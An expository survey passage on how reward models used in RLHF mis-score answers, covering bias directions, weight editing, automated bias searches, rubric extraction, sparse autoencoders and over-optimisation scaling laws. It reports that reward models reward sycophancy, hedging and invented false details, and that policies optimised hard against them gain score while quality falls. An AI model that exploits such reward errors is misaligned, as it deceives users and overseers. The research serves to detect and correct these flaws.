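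A probe that reads verbosity accurately doesn't prove that verbosity affects the score. The network beneath the head represents many properties of a text, and the head may give some of them no weight. To find out whether the score depends on the direction, researchers remove it:

h_null = h − α(p·h)p.

This is called null-space projection. With α = 1, it sets the answer's position along p to zero and leaves everything at right angles to p unchanged.

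Suppose h has only two entries, one for verbosity and one for correctness. A concise correct solution has the values (1, 2), a verbose correct one (3, 2) and a concise wrong one (1, 1.2). If the head's weights are −0.5 and 1, the scores are 1.5, 0.5 and 0.7, so the wrong solution scores higher than the verbose correct one. The probe points along the first entry, and removing that direction changes the scores to 2, 2 and 1.2, so both correct solutions now score higher than the wrong one. Another reward model might have the same entries but weights of 0 and 1. The probe would detect verbosity just as well there, but removing its direction would change no score because the head gives verbosity zero weight.

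Removing the direction p therefore gives causal evidence, as a counterfactual edit does, because it changes one thing inside the network and holds the rest fixed. It shows that the score depends on p, but p may represent more than its name suggests. If the verbose solutions were also more repetitive, the probe will have picked up repetition too.

On the maths problems, removing the verbosity direction narrowed the accuracy gap between concise and verbose solutions in all five reward models. The gap fell from 25.0 to 6.4 points in the AllenAI model and from 13.9 to 3.1 in the larger Skywork-Qwen model, but only from 7.5 to 5.5 in the Skywork-Llama model. In the newer models, accuracy on concise solutions hardly changed. The DeBERTa model's accuracy on verbose solutions dropped from 83.7% to 46.6%, which confirms that it had been scoring length rather than correctness.

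The removal worked even better for hedging. The average loss of accuracy from hedging a correct answer fell from 22.6 points to almost nothing. Afterwards, the reward models tended to score a direct answer above a hedged one when they could identify the right answer, and tended to do the opposite when they couldn't. The removal worked only partly for position. The standard deviation of the DeBERTa model's accuracy across the four positions on multiple-choice maths questions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, but the Skywork-Llama model's stayed at about 7.6.

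To check whether the removals had made the reward models less accurate, Fein and colleagues ran RewardBench 2 again. Average accuracy was 70.1% before any removal and 69.3% after they removed the directions for length, position, uncertainty and stated confidence. The verbosity direction came from maths problems, but removing it also reduced the DeBERTa model's correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2, from 0.61 to 0.07.

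In best-of-64 selection on new maths problems, the removal nearly eliminated the correlation between score and length among answers to the same question. The average accuracy of the selected answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, and that gain came entirely from the DeBERTa model. The newer models had hardly any such correlation to remove. The penalty in the earlier test appeared when the researchers stretched a solution to nearly three times its length, which a policy might rarely do on its own.

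Full removal isn't always the best choice. In a related test, Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured how well the label a reward model scored highest correlated with correctness. In the larger Skywork-Qwen model, removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. In the Skywork-Llama model, full removal also took out useful information about correctness and lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half as much (α = 0.5) left it unchanged.

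The method also worked poorly on sycophancy, for a similar reason. Removing the direction for agreeing with the user cut the larger Skywork-Qwen model's acceptance of wrong suggestions on BigBench from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also cut the model's acceptance of correct suggestions from 57.0% to 16.8% when the model had been wrong. On multiple-choice maths questions, the removal made the AllenAI model accept wrong suggestions more often (from 75.6% to 88.7%) and correct ones much less often (from 96.3% to 27.6%).

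A correction that reduced only the harmful agreement would need a direction that separates users who are right from users who are wrong. Fein and colleagues looked for one by training simple classifiers on h. They scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifiers scored only 0.49 to 0.77 for the two kinds of agreement, compared with at least 0.81 for hedging and at least 0.84 for length.

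The researchers conclude that length, hedging and position are simple biases, which a linear correction can mostly handle, while sycophancy and model style are complex ones. The evidence that style is complex is weaker. In some reward models, their classifiers detected style about as well as position, and removing one direction made both hard to detect. Length was not simple in every model. In the smallest Skywork model, a classifier could still detect length fairly well (0.77) after the researchers removed one direction, so the network must represent it in several directions.

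### Editing only the reward head

If the head is linear, removing a direction from h gives the same scores as removing it from the head's weights, because

w·(h − (p·h)p) = (w − (w·p)p)·h.

A developer can therefore correct the reward model once, by changing w, and then use it as before. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) build on this idea in *BIASREDUCER*. They prepare one edit for each of several attributes, including length, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji use, and then choose which edits to apply to each new dataset.

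To measure the attributes inside the reward model, they train an encoder based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes h with a small number of active components. They tie one component to each attribute. The length component, for example, has to track differences in word count between real answers, and to rise when a rewrite lengthens an answer and fall when it shortens one. Another training term absorbs changes that all rewrites share, such as corrected typos, to keep them out of the named components.

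For each attribute, the researchers calculate the direction C in which h varies together with that component, and edit the weights:

w_new = w − λ × (w·C)/(C·C) × C

This leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With λ = 1, this is null-space projection along C. For each attribute, Liu, Miao and colleagues choose the λ that changes the scores most without reducing accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a set amount.

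Choosing edits for a new dataset requires no human labels. The method ranks the attributes twice, by how strongly the reward varies with each one in that dataset and by how much each edit would change the scores. It then combines the rankings and applies either the top edit or several together. With 200 unlabelled examples from each part of a dataset, it made the same choice as with all the data 97% of the time.

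The researchers tested five reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks of pairs in which superficial features can mislead. Combining several edits raised average accuracy by 8.3 percentage points on RM-Bench-Hard, 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. Retraining the models with an established bias-reduction method raised it less, by 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points respectively, although it did better than the edits for two of the five models on JudgeBiasBench.

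The largest gain was on Arena-StyleConflict, which Liu, Miao and colleagues built from human votes in which style conflicts with the preferred answer. The unedited reward models chose the preferred answer only 32.8% of the time, well below chance, and the edited ones chose it 50.8% of the time. On average, the edits stopped style from misleading the models, but the models still could not pick out the answer that people preferred.

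The choice of direction mattered a great deal. A sparse autoencoder also has a decoder, which rebuilds the network's input from the active components, using one direction for each. When the researchers edited along the decoder's direction for each attribute instead of C, a single edit gained only about half a point on each benchmark, compared with 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points with C. The reward apparently depended on the attributes mainly through directions that vary with them but differ from the decoder's.

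Liu, Miao and colleagues also report less sycophancy in policies trained on an edited reward model, which seems to conflict with Fein and colleagues' finding that sycophancy resists linear correction. Both could be right, because we'd expect sycophancy to fall if an edit discouraged all agreement, including agreement with users who are correct.

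## Searching for rewarded features nobody has named

Each test in the previous section measured whether a reward model overrates a feature that someone already suspected, such as length or confidence. Tests like these can't find features that nobody has thought to test.

Researchers can also search for rewarded features without suspecting a particular one beforehand. They can score every possible answer of a certain kind and see which ones score highest. They can have a language model propose features and then test them, write criteria that reproduce the reward model's choices, or break the network's internal activity into components.

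### Scoring every one-word answer

A reward model can score any text, so a researcher can test every possible answer if the answers are short enough. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. The Llama-based models have about 128,000 tokens and the Gemma-based ones about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code. The scores are comparable because all the answers respond to the same prompt, and the search includes tokens that researchers might not have thought to test.

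The rankings differed a great deal, even between two reward models from the same developer. A 2-billion-parameter model built on Gemma gave some of its highest scores to "LOVE", "felicity" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every stranger's life is as vivid as one's own. A 3-billion-parameter model built on Llama ranked "freedom" first, with "opportunity" and "discovery" also near the top. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to violent words, slurs and profanities, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to code fragments such as ".assertFalse".

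The researchers attribute the first pattern to harmlessness training and the second to helpfulness training. This is an informed guess, since developers document their training data poorly. The later study of values by Christian and colleagues used the same exhaustive scoring to trace some of the differences to the base models.

The wording of the question also changed which differences between words affected the scores most. Christian and colleagues compared the scores with published ratings of how positive or negative words are. When the question asked for the greatest thing ever, positive words scored higher, and eight of the ten reward models distinguished very positive words from mildly positive ones more sharply than very negative words from mildly negative ones. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher, and on average the scores were more sensitive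 to differences among negative words, though only five models showed this clearly.

Many tokens scored low on both questions, while "sonder" and noncommittal words such as "depends" scored high on both, so the ranking for "worst" was not the reverse of the ranking for "best". The researchers suggest that asking labellers only which answer is better may weaken reward models' ability to tell bad answers from terrible ones. They did not test this, which would require training reward models on comparisons that asked for the worse answer.

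Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. The relationship was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which might explain the result, so the researchers adjusted for how positive each word was. After that, the relationship held in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". The preference for common words is therefore well supported for "worst" but much less so for "best" and "greatest". The researchers suspect that it comes from the base model, which learned to predict common words more often.

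In the most worrying result, both of the models described above ranked an ordinary word for a minority group (Black people in one case, gay people in the other) near the bottom of their answers to a positively worded question. The researchers then compared the reward models' rankings with a human ranking from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. The human ranking was based on 1.8 million comparisons of about 7,500 items by 12,515 users. "Black people" was about 200th in the human ranking and, on average, about 6,600th in the reward models' rankings.

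Christian and colleagues propose that such words often appear in the hateful text that labellers reject and rarely in the answers they choose, so the reward model learns to penalise the word itself. Research has found the same mistake in hate-speech detectors. However, Christian and colleagues did not trace the effect to particular training data, and the human ranking is only a rough basis for comparison. The site's users are not a representative sample, and their ranking had an average rank correlation of only 0.29 with those of the reward models, compared with 0.55 between pairs of reward models. "Electronics" also fell, from 78th to about 4,000th, so a large fall is not in itself evidence of prejudice. The words' place near the bottom of the full token rankings is harder to dismiss.

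Scoring every possible answer becomes impractical beyond a single token, because a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 65 billion two-token answers. For longer answers, the researchers used a search algorithm that starts with an arbitrary string and keeps swapping tokens to raise the score. On the original question, it found a short string consisting of "LIFE", some asterisks and a full stop, which the small Gemma-based model scored at 9.4, compared with 4.6 for the best single token, "LOVE". Punctuation and formatting apparently mattered more than the choice between the best words. For longer strings, the search produced ungrammatical mixtures of praise, asterisks and emoji.

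Reward models learn from answers of dozens or hundreds of words, so most single tokens are unlike anything in their training. A word that scores badly alone might have no effect inside a sentence. For example, a reward model may score an answer about the history of civil rights well even though the answer has to name the people whose rights were at stake, and those names score badly alone. The rankings are therefore more useful for suggesting what to test than as evidence about ordinary answers. A researcher could test a word with counterfactual pairs, which are full-length answers that are identical except for that word. Christian and colleagues did not formally test their main findings on longer answers, and they say it is unclear how the scores would interact with the KL penalty during training.

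### Having a language model propose features

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, searched for biases in how a reward model scores full-length answers. A reward model should favour some features, such as correct facts, so they counted a feature as a bias only if it raised the reward on average across counterfactual pairs and an LLM judge preferred the version with the feature less than half the time. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge in place of people, who would have cost far more. The reward model was the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Llama model that leads RewardBench 2.

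The researchers wrote 20 topics, such as debugging Python code or seeking support for a conspiracy theory, and had language models generate prompts on each. They searched each topic separately because a reward model's preferences can depend on the subject. In a preliminary test of seven formatting features, the Skywork model favoured only bold text on a broad mixture of prompts, but it also strongly favoured lists when users asked for a how-to guide. The search then ran as a loop:

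1. **Propose.** Six open language models answered the prompts, and the reward model scored their answers. Another language model looked at the scored answers and suggested features that might explain the differences. After merging similar suggestions, the researchers had 64 candidates.
2. **Test.** A language model rewrote answers to add each candidate feature while changing as little else as possible. The reward model and the judge then compared the two versions.
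3. **Select.** The search kept the candidates that best combined a large gain in reward with a low preference from the judge.
4. **Mutate.** A language model wrote four variations on each survivor, and these went back to the testing step.

The researchers did not tell the model that made the suggestions that it was looking for biases in a reward model, because they feared it would default to the well-known ones. They also reversed the scores they showed it, so that the answers the reward model scored highest looked like the worst. This encouraged it to look for faults in those answers.

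After five rounds, the researchers tested the finalists on new prompts, using rewriters from three companies to reduce the risk that one rewriter's side effects would create a false bias. They then removed duplicates and kept only the candidates they considered undesirable, which left 17 from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 passed a strict significance test for both the reward model and the judge.

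The strangest candidate was putting three spaces between words, which the search reached more or less by accident. One of the sampled answers about politics contained a typo, so the language model proposed spelling mistakes as a feature. Adding them lowered the reward by 0.40, and repeating words, a variation on that idea, lowered it by 0.76. But the next variation, extra spacing between words, raised the reward by 0.91, and triple spacing raised it by 0.41. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.41 means the triple-spaced answer would win 60% of comparisons, but the judge preferred it only 3% of the time. The reward model's preference for triple spacing also appeared on most of the other topics that called for conversational text.

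None of the original answers had triple spaces, so nobody could have found this preference by studying those answers and their scores. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, for the same reason, a policy might never learn to use triple spaces.

Another case is more relevant to users. For questions about plausible events that never happened, one candidate feature from the search was a short quotation from a named official. In one example, the original answer was that no information about a newspaper's corrections could be provided, and the rewritten answer added a denial from an invented editor. The researchers suspected a broader preference, so they also tested adding specific, false details that were not obviously wrong. This raised the reward by an average of 2.52 points, which corresponds to winning 93% of comparisons, but the judge preferred the answers with invented details only 16% of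 the time.

This fits Wen, Zhong and colleagues' finding that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing. Wang and colleagues speculate that reward models encouraged this, though the two studies used different reward models. The case also shows that the search can turn up a narrow symptom of a wider preference, as it did with the fake quotation.

Some other candidates need a further check. In one published pair, the original answer is "I can't help with that." The rewritten one adds a suggestion to see a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress, which more than triples its length. The rewriters had instructions to keep the length about the same, but that was hardly possible with a five-word answer. If the reward model penalises bare refusals, almost any extra sentence might raise the score. Adding an unrelated sentence of the same length instead would show how much of the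 gain comes from the advice itself.

Under this definition, the search also misses any preference that the reward model shares with the judge. If both the reward model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overrated polished prose, the search would count polish as a good quality and discard it.

To find out what else the search might miss, the researchers planted three biases and checked whether the language model would propose them. The biases favored opening with a word like "Sure", using section headers and using lists. The researchers made two copies of an ordinary reward model's scores. They added a bonus to answers with the feature in one copy and subtracted the same amount in the other, which stood in for the judge. They then added random noise to both. The language model still proposed the opening phrase when the noise was much larger than the bonus. The share of sampled answers with the feature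 mattered more, and the language model did best when the sample included many answers with the feature and many without it.

Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the search probably hasn't missed any obvious and pervasive bias. But they made only ten attempts in each setting, and success under heavy noise suggests that the language model was partly naming familiar chatbot habits regardless of the scores. The test therefore provides little evidence about unfamiliar features such as triple spacing, which the search can reach only through mutation. Five rounds of small variations did appear to find more biases than one large round with the same total of 320 candidates, but the researchers ran each version only once.

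A proposed feature can also be a short program instead of a description. In Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), *UNMASK*, a language model writes each hypothesis as a test that returns true or false for any text, so a computer can count the feature across a whole dataset without using another language model. The method then uses counterfactual edits to test whether a trained model relies on the features that correlate with the labels. In a well-known dataset of sentence pairs, for example, the word "never" often goes with the label "contradiction", but a classifier trained on the data may have learned to ignore it. Of ten features that correlated with the labels, one classifier relied on nine and another on only six. On RewardBench 2, Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the stages that look for correlations in the data, so those results describe the benchmark's answers and don't establish what any reward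 model uses.

### Training a model to explain the scores

The search by Wang and colleagues has to start again for each new topic. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model, called an explainer, to read two answers and name features that could account for the difference in their scores. Once trained, the explainer can be used on any new pair of answers.

The researchers first train the explainer to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o. It then proposes several features for each pair of answers. For each feature, the researchers check whether adding it to the lower-scoring answer raises that answer's score, and whether removing it from the higher-scoring answer lowers that answer's score. Features that pass both tests become the chosen examples for DPO, and the rest become the rejected ones. The reward model's scores thus replace human labels, and training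 favours explanations that predict the reward model's behaviour over those that only sound plausible.

The researchers trained explainers of 4 to 12 billion parameters for three reward models and tested them on 300 new pairs, with three features per pair. Between 38% and 48% of the proposed features passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without special training and 19% to 23% for an earlier method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. If rewriting moved the scores up or down at random, as many as a quarter of the features could pass by chance. Training on the reward model's feedback helped, but more than half of the explanations still failed, so such explanations should be tested before they are believed.

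He and colleagues also used the explainer to look for biases in one of the reward models, RM-Mistral-7B. From 50 pairs they derived six possible biases: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details, adding neighbouring topics, decisive phrasing, and precise statements of uncertainty. Their example of the last adds to the answer "You can expect around 70% accuracy" that the result will stay close to this with "roughly 80–90% confidence". Fein and colleagues found that a blunt "I'm not entirely sure" lowered the score in other reward models. The two findings concern different models, but they suggest that "hedging" may be too broad to treat as one feature, since numerical hedges can sound expert.

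To correct the suspected biases, the researchers added these features to rejected answers and trained the reward model to keep scoring those answers below the preferred ones. RM-Mistral's accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial tricks, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data, which requires no knowledge of the biases, achieved most of that gain, raising accuracy to 76.2%. Knowing the biases helped more on a second test, JudgeBiasBench, where accuracy rose from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% for ordinary data.

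### Extracting a rubric

Instead of looking for one feature at a time, researchers can try to write down everything that matters to a reward model as a rubric. Sodhi and colleagues built a system for this at OpenAI, called Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO). It needs only pairs of answers and the reward model's scores for them. An LLM judge compares the same pairs using a candidate rubric, and ARGO looks for the rubric that makes the judge's preferences match the reward model's as closely as possible. Formally, it minimises the average over all pairs of

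KL(reward model's probability of preferring answer 1 ‖ judge's probability of preferring answer 1).

RLHF uses the same divergence to measure how far a policy has moved, but here it is applied to a choice between two answers. For the basil answers, the score gap of 0.8 gives the confident answer a 0.69 probability of being preferred. A judge that also put it at 0.69 would have a divergence of zero, one that put it at 0.5 would have 0.07, and one that put it at 0.9 would have 0.17, even though it picked the same answer as the reward model. A good rubric therefore has to reproduce the strength of the preferences as well as their direction.

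A language model writes the rubrics and improves through reinforcement learning. In each round, it writes several rubrics, the judge applies each one to the training pairs, and the learning algorithm makes the model more likely to write rubrics that match the reward model well. The system then reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the language model's prompt to include what worked and what didn't. In one run, the early rubrics had many special rules, such as a cap on the total score if an answer contained an invented citation. Most of these rules were gone from the later rubrics, which matched the reward model better.

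The rubrics for the general users' and the policy experts' reward models also differed on how to handle uncertainty. The general users' rubric favoured accepting the user's premise and penalised refusing to guess. The experts' rubric favoured asking a targeted question over giving a half-answer based on a guess. It also penalised answers in which the model offered a menu of options or claimed to have done something it hadn't, such as sending an email, and it favoured refusals of under 60 words.

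A third reward model was trained on people's judgements of how web pages looked. Its rubric gave most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one example, it preferred the better-looking of two pages even though some of that page's buttons were broken. The rubric pointed to this gap, which the developers could confirm by clicking the buttons.

For the general users, ARGO's rubrics were more accurate on new pairs when trained on the reward model's preferences (about 76%) than when trained directly on the human labels (about 64%). Sodhi and colleagues think this is because the reward model smooths out noise in the human choices. That is plausible, but the way accuracy was measured may also explain part of the gap. In the main experiments, accuracy meant agreement with the reward model. If the same measure applied here, rubrics trained to match the reward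 model had an advantage. In either case, the best rubrics still disagreed with the choices they were meant to explain on about one pair in four.

Even a rubric with much higher accuracy might not describe how the reward model arrives at its scores. Suppose a reward model scores only length, and the longer answer is also the more confident one in 85% of pairs. The rubric "prefer the more confident answer" would agree with the reward model 85% of the time, and a developer who read it would try to correct a preference for confidence that didn't exist. Making answers more confident without changing their length would reveal the mistake, because the judge's verdict would change and the reward model's score wouldn't.

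A capable language model acting as the judge can also often pick the correct answer without a rubric, so it would agree with a decent reward model on many pairs anyway. To measure how much the rubric explains, one would have to compare the judge's accuracy with and without it. Two quite different rubrics could give about the same accuracy, because the judge interprets words like "helpful" in its own way. And rubrics consist of reasons that make sense to readers, so a rubric would probably not list triple spacing as a mark of a good answer, even if the reward model gave it higher scores.

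Sodhi and colleagues also note that ARGO learns one rubric for a whole domain, which may be too coarse when the prompts range from sales reports to legal documents. They don't know whether removing an unwanted preference from a rubric, and then training a policy against a judge that uses the edited version, would remove the behaviour.

### Splitting the network's activity into features

Researchers can also search inside the network, but a single number in one of its layers rarely has a clear meaning. The network represents many more properties than a layer has numbers, so each number helps represent many of them.

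A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these properties. Its encoder turns the list of numbers h from one layer into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild h from the few entries that remain:

z = TopK(W_enc(h − b))

rebuilt h = W_dec z + b.

W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, b is a fixed offset, and TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the rebuilt h as close as possible to the original. Because the autoencoder can use only a few entries for any one text, each entry tends to represent something that recurs across texts, such as web addresses or apologies. Researchers call these entries features. They identify what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, or by asking a language model what those texts have in common.

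Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, used this method on a reward model of about 7 billion parameters that other developers had trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They trained autoencoders with about 32,000 features each on six of its layers, then looked for the features that mattered most in the 2,000 pairs with the largest gaps between the chosen and rejected answers.

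The direct way to measure a feature's effect is to set it to zero, run the rest of the network and see how the score changes. Doing this for 32,000 features would have taken too long, so the researchers first estimated each effect from the gradient, which shows how fast the score changes as the feature gets stronger. This method, called attribution patching, gave them a shortlist of 300 features, which they then set to zero one at a time to measure the real effects.

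One feature on the shortlist responded to "I don't know". Removing it raised the score of one answer from 4.79 to 6.02 and had no effect on the other answer in the pair, where the feature wasn't active. Other features lowered the score for web addresses and repeated text, or raised it for politeness and giving in to the user. The researchers tested these findings by writing new answers. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct statement about the capital of France raised its score, and so did telling the user "You're right" and admitting to a mistake.

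Removing the relevant features narrowed these gaps in score but often did not close them. Several features can represent the same idea. When the researchers removed the main feature for repeated text, part of the penalty remained, and they found a second feature that responded to the punctuation after the repetition. Removing both still did not eliminate the penalty. The autoencoders for later layers were less accurate and harder to interpret, and the researchers had no successful test for some features, such as those for famous names and films.

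A reader of the post counted how often some of these phrases appeared in the training comparisons. In 940 pairs only the rejected answer contained a web address beginning with "https://", while in 199 pairs only the chosen one did. The reward model had apparently learned a real pattern in the labels but applied it too widely. For "I don't know" the counts were much closer, at 230 and 165 respectively.

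The counts also give some support to another reader's objection that the post did not show that autoencoders find more than a simple method developers already use. Developers look through high-scoring answers, notice that they often contain "thank you", and check whether adding the phrase raises the score. Riggs and Brinkmann replied that features also help to isolate an effect. Someone who shortens an answer to test for length might delete a final full stop without noticing, and a change in the punctuation feature would reveal it. That is an advantage, but Riggs and Brinkmann did not compare the two methods.

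A different approach is to build the features into the reward model from the start. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, took Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and trained an autoencoder on the middle layer, using only the last token of each sentence so that the features would reflect whole sentences more than single words. They then threw away all the later layers and put a scalar head directly on the features. They call the result SARM. It learns from ordinary comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, and its score is a plain sum:

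r(x, y) = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M,

where z is the strength of each feature and w is its weight. There is no need to estimate a feature's effect, because it is the product of the two. If an answer activates three features with strengths of 4, 2 and 1, and their weights are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5, they contribute 1.2, −0.4 and 0.5, and the score is 1.3. A developer who thought the second feature shouldn't count could set its weight to zero. This answer would then score 1.7, and answers without the feature would keep their old scores.

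Zhang and colleagues changed the weights of a group of safety features in this way and report that the scores shifted as intended on the target data and hardly changed elsewhere. They also report better performance than conventional reward models. Although each score is an exact sum of the features' contributions, the descriptions of those features, written by GPT-4o, are imprecise. One description, for a feature with a positive weight, covers calculations, programming and stories with "a technical or structured theme". A developer who learned that this feature had raised a score would still not know whether the reward model favoured correct working or just a technical appearance.

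SARM also can't explain a reward model already in use, because it is a new model that has to be trained. *SteerRM* (2026) works on existing reward models. It compares answers that differ only in format or style, finds the features that respond to the difference, and suppresses them whenever the reward model scores an answer. This requires no retraining, but someone has to choose which formats to compare, so they must already suspect that those formats affect the score. *SAFER* (2025) also starts from a chosen subject, safety, and uses the features it finds to alter or clean the preference data.

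The evidence so far favours working with text for an open-ended search. Wang and colleagues also searched for undesirable autoencoder features that raised the reward. They found this less fruitful than having a language model propose features, though they think it is worth further study.

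## Over-optimisation: when the score rises and quality falls

The methods described so far test for a reward model's errors one at a time. Selecting answers for a high score brings out many errors at once, because an answer can score highly either by being good or by being overrated.

Suppose a policy's answers to a prompt vary in true quality, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds a random error of the same size to each. The highest-scoring of 16 answers then has an average score of 2.50 but an average quality of only 1.25. The other half of the score is error. Choosing by true quality would have given 1.77. Gao and colleagues prove that if quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the share of the score that reflects quality is

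variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

Average quality is half the average score, however many answers the system samples. With 1,000 samples, the average score is 4.58 and the average quality is 2.29. Random error of this kind makes the score overstate quality, but quality still rises as the system samples more answers.

Quality falls only if some bad answers score very highly. Suppose the reward model scores 99% of answers perfectly, but the remaining 1% are fluent nonsense that has a quality of −2 and scores above everything else. The model still ranks about 98% of pairs correctly. Best-of-16 returns nonsense only 15% of the time, and the average quality is 1.21. Best-of-100 returns nonsense 63% of the time, and the average quality drops to −0.35, worse than picking an answer at random, even though the score has risen. This is over-optimisation, an example of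 Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

### The gold-reward experiment

Tracking true quality through many training runs would take a huge number of human labels. Gao and colleagues avoided this by replacing the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treating its score, the gold reward, as the true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the answer with the higher gold reward, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on about 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-N or PPO, and recorded both scores without using the gold reward in the optimisation.

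One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge" (proxy 0.23, gold 0.48). With 100 samples, it was a description of a tornado full of sharp debris (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). Results for single prompts are noisy, but averages over many prompts followed smooth curves.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the one it started from. Measured from the starting policy's average, the gold reward was close to

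best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d).

The values of a and b depend on the method and the proxy. The a term describes the gain, and the b term describes the loss from over-optimisation. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is a − 2bd, so the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), where it is a²/(4b). The whole gain has disappeared at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, so the gold reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it is b × exp(a/b − 1). The gain disappears at 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the divergence.

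For example, with invented coefficients of a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-N peaks at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples, and gives a gold reward of 1.25. With invented coefficients of a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, reinforcement learning peaks at d = 7.4, or 55 nats, with a gold reward of 1.48. In the actual experiment, reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-N, so the same divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

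The evidence is stronger for the best-of-N formula than for the reinforcement learning formula. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep gain, but the researchers kept it because the alternatives fitted worse.

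Larger proxies did better. With reinforcement learning, the same coefficient *a* fitted proxies of every size, while *b* fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so the peak came later and was higher. Gao and colleagues think *b* mostly reflects answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, which would mean that larger reward models are better at judging unfamiliar answers.

Training proxies on more comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons instead of one made no difference to the gold reward.

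Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

### How far to train with a given amount of data

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

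√(the smaller of log M and K).

The reasoning starts from a fact about random draws. The best of n draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. Two things limit how many answers a policy can in effect choose between. A divergence of K allows it to pick the best of roughly exp(K) answers. And M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so if a fraction p of those are relevant to a new prompt, the data can at most identify the best of 2pM. Whichever number is smaller sets the limit. For a gold reward with standard deviation σ, Aouad and colleagues prove that

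gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)).

They also show that a well-chosen set of comparisons produces a gain of the same order, even when the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and are therefore sometimes wrong.

This suggests allowing a divergence of about log(pM). A lower limit leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a higher one risks over-optimisation with no prospect of further gain. Best-of-N has a divergence of about log N − 1, so the number of samples should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. With a hundred times as much data, developers can use a hundred times as many samples, which adds about 4.6 nats of divergence. However, nobody knows p for a real dataset, so developers can use the rule to decide how much to raise the limit as they collect more data, but not where to set it at first.

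To test the effect of data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, much larger than the one in the original experiment. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-N with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any N.

For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A line in log M explained 99.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant, while lines in √M and M explained 80.3% and 57.1%. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better than all three alternatives. Adding random errors that changed about a third of the labels made the fits slightly looser but didn't change the overall pattern.

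If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about a quarter. A further hundredfold increase, to 30 million, raises it by another 17%. The fitted lines also have an intercept, so the real percentages will differ, but the second hundredfold increase still adds only 83% as much as the first. Better labels or a larger reward model may therefore be a better use of money than many more comparisons of the same kind.

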